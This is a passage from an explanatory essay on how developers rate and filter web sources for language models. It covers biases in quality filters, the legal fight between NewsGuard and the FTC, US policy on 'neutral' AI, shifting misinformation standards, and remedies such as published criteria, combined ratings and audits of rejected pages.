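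Filters can also favor different languages depending on how developers trained them. Ostendorff found that the DCLM filter gave non-English websites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while a filter from Nvidia favored English sites, at 0.49 to 0.37. Developers of English corpora usually remove other languages first, so the DCLM scores may not matter for them. But a developer who ran either filter on a multilingual collection would mostly be selecting text by language.

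A text can score high on quality and still be harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters by what they removed and found that most toxic content passed the quality filters. Filters that compared documents with a reference set removed 11.2% to 44.6% of mentions of named entities, while a list of banned words removed 1% to 4.2%. A filter can therefore remove much of the web's content about a group without making the rest much safer.

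Benchmarks may not reveal such losses. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) divided a large web corpus by region and cultural topic, and found that some regions had more than 100 times as much text as others. No benchmark covered 21% of the combinations of region and topic. A developer who tuned a filter by benchmark scores could delete every page in one of those groups without changing the scores. Training the filter on examples from the benchmarks may not solve this, because Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers trained that way could still learn irrelevant features.

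### Political disputes over ratings

Disputes over publisher ratings have reached the US courts. Advertisers use NewsGuard's scores to decide where to place ads, so a low score can cost a publisher money. Conservative critics, including the TV channel Newsmax, accuse NewsGuard of rating conservative outlets unfairly. NewsGuard answers that it applies the same published criteria to every site and that its ratings are opinions protected by the First Amendment.

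The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, investigated NewsGuard. It also set conditions on a merger between advertising companies, restricting their use of ratings like NewsGuard's. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a report openly hostile to the FTC, presents the FTC's actions as an attack on free speech. The FTC says its work in this area protects competition. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and several states took action against the largest advertising agencies, which the FTC accused of collusion.

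By early October 2026, the case had reached a federal appeals court in Washington. The judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

Whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate or biased is a separate question from whether advertisers colluded in using them or whether the government had a right to interfere. A court ruling would not establish whether a score of 60 predicts more errors than a score of 80. But developers who use the scores have to consider legal and political risks as well as accuracy.

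The US government has also set standards for language models themselves. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that models should not favor ideological positions, and the order's main example of such a position is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts.

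Supporters of the order can point to real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Critics object that an administration with strong political views shouldn't judge which answers are neutral. The truth-seeking principle is close to what a careful reviewer would want, but it doesn't specify who decides which information is "reliable", which is the disputed part of any grade.

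The FTC has since proposed its own policy statement on the accuracy of AI answers, which was open for public comment until the end of July 2026. The agency's chairman says the aim is objectivity and accuracy, while Techdirt argues that the policy would let the agency punish companies for answers it considers "woke". Both sides in these disputes say they are defending accuracy, so a developer can't avoid the conflict by promising to rate sources on accuracy alone.

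### Standards that change

Ratings can also go out of date when standards change, even when the facts stay the same. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the Covid virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as governments and scientists took the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. A classifier trained on Facebook's decisions in March would have learned a rule that the company dropped two months later.

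Yee (2025) argues in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* that this is a general problem. People judge misinformation by the standards of their communities, and those standards shift, so a model trained on past judgments steadily becomes less suitable. Yee rejects larger fixed training sets as inadequate and social engineering as unethical, and prefers to keep collecting new judgments. Yee concludes that even with new judgments, such models would at most be recommender systems, not detectors of truth.

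Some ratings depend on value judgments more than others. Whether an article counts as misinformation may depend on a community's standards, but whether a journal has retracted a trial does not. A developer can keep a rating useful for longer by storing the dated facts behind it, such as "retracted in September 2025", and using them to make the overall judgment when someone asks a question.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises a related problem of circularity. Developers need a reliable method to identify misinformation, but to know that the method is reliable, they must already know which texts are misinformation. They could rely on expert consensus, but experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, and their consensus changes. Findings that will almost certainly last, such as that the Sun is a star, are too few and too rarely disputed to test a method meant for political questions.

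This circularity is easier to escape in medicine than in politics, because later trials and retractions provide a partly independent check. Djulbegovic and colleagues made such a check when they compared Cochrane grades with later updates. On political questions, later events often don't settle who was right. The paper's own proposal is to let many human intermediaries, who pass expert knowledge on to the public, contest each other's claims, with AI as only one participant. That would expose more mistakes, but developers would still have no guidance on what weight to use in the meantime.

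### Remedies for contested ratings

Publishing the criteria is the easiest remedy and makes the others possible. NewsGuard, Wikipedia's editors and the GRADE working group publish theirs, and the US order on language models allows companies to meet part of its neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. But readers can learn little about a trained classifier from its criteria. For example, the instruction to rate pages for educational value doesn't mention dialect, so readers can't tell from it whether the classifier favors some dialects. Developers should also publish what their filters remove, broken down by subject, region and dialect. Publishing the criteria has a drawback, since advertisers and propagandists can write pages to suit them.

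Using several sets of ratings reduces dependence on any one organization, but averaging them can hide a dispute. With the weights that Chandra and colleagues used (40% Media Bias/Fact Check, 35% Ad Fontes and 25% NewsGuard), a site on which the raters disagree sharply, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30, gets an average of 0.715. A site on which they agree, with scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.76, gets the same average. A retrieval system could show the separate scores or mark the first site as disputed. Whoever chooses the weights also has to justify them.

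Letting users choose the weights comes closest to Jeffrey's proposal. A retrieval system can do this by making the source priors adjustable for each user. In the earlier example, a pooled analysis of vinegar trials scored 0.52 and a promotional blog post scored 0.40. The blog post would rank first for any user who raised the prior for blogs from 0.50 to above about 0.65. Some users would have good reasons to raise it, such as wanting to read patients' own accounts of a treatment.

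If users could rank sources themselves, some would favor those that confirm what they want to believe, and a mistaken choice about vaccines can harm people who had no part in it. Most users would probably never change the settings, so most answers would still depend on the developer's default. A reasonable compromise is to let users change the ranking but always show retractions and other serious warnings. Users can't adjust the weights in a pretrained model, which is a strong reason to keep disputed ratings out of pretraining.

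Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they mostly help people who know about their rating and have the resources to contest it. Newsmax can complain about its score, but a woman whose blog about living with lupus is dropped from a corpus because of her dialect will never find out. Developers should therefore look for such mistakes themselves by having people review random samples of rejected pages from different groups. If reviewers found that a filter had wrongly rejected 8% of 1,000 pages in one group and 5% of 1,000 in another, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

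Someone would still have to decide what counts as a wrongful rejection, and the reviewers should include people who know the group's language and subjects. If an appeal succeeds after a developer has used the old rating in pretraining, the developer has to wait until the next model to correct it, and can do so only if the team has kept a record of which pages it removed and why.
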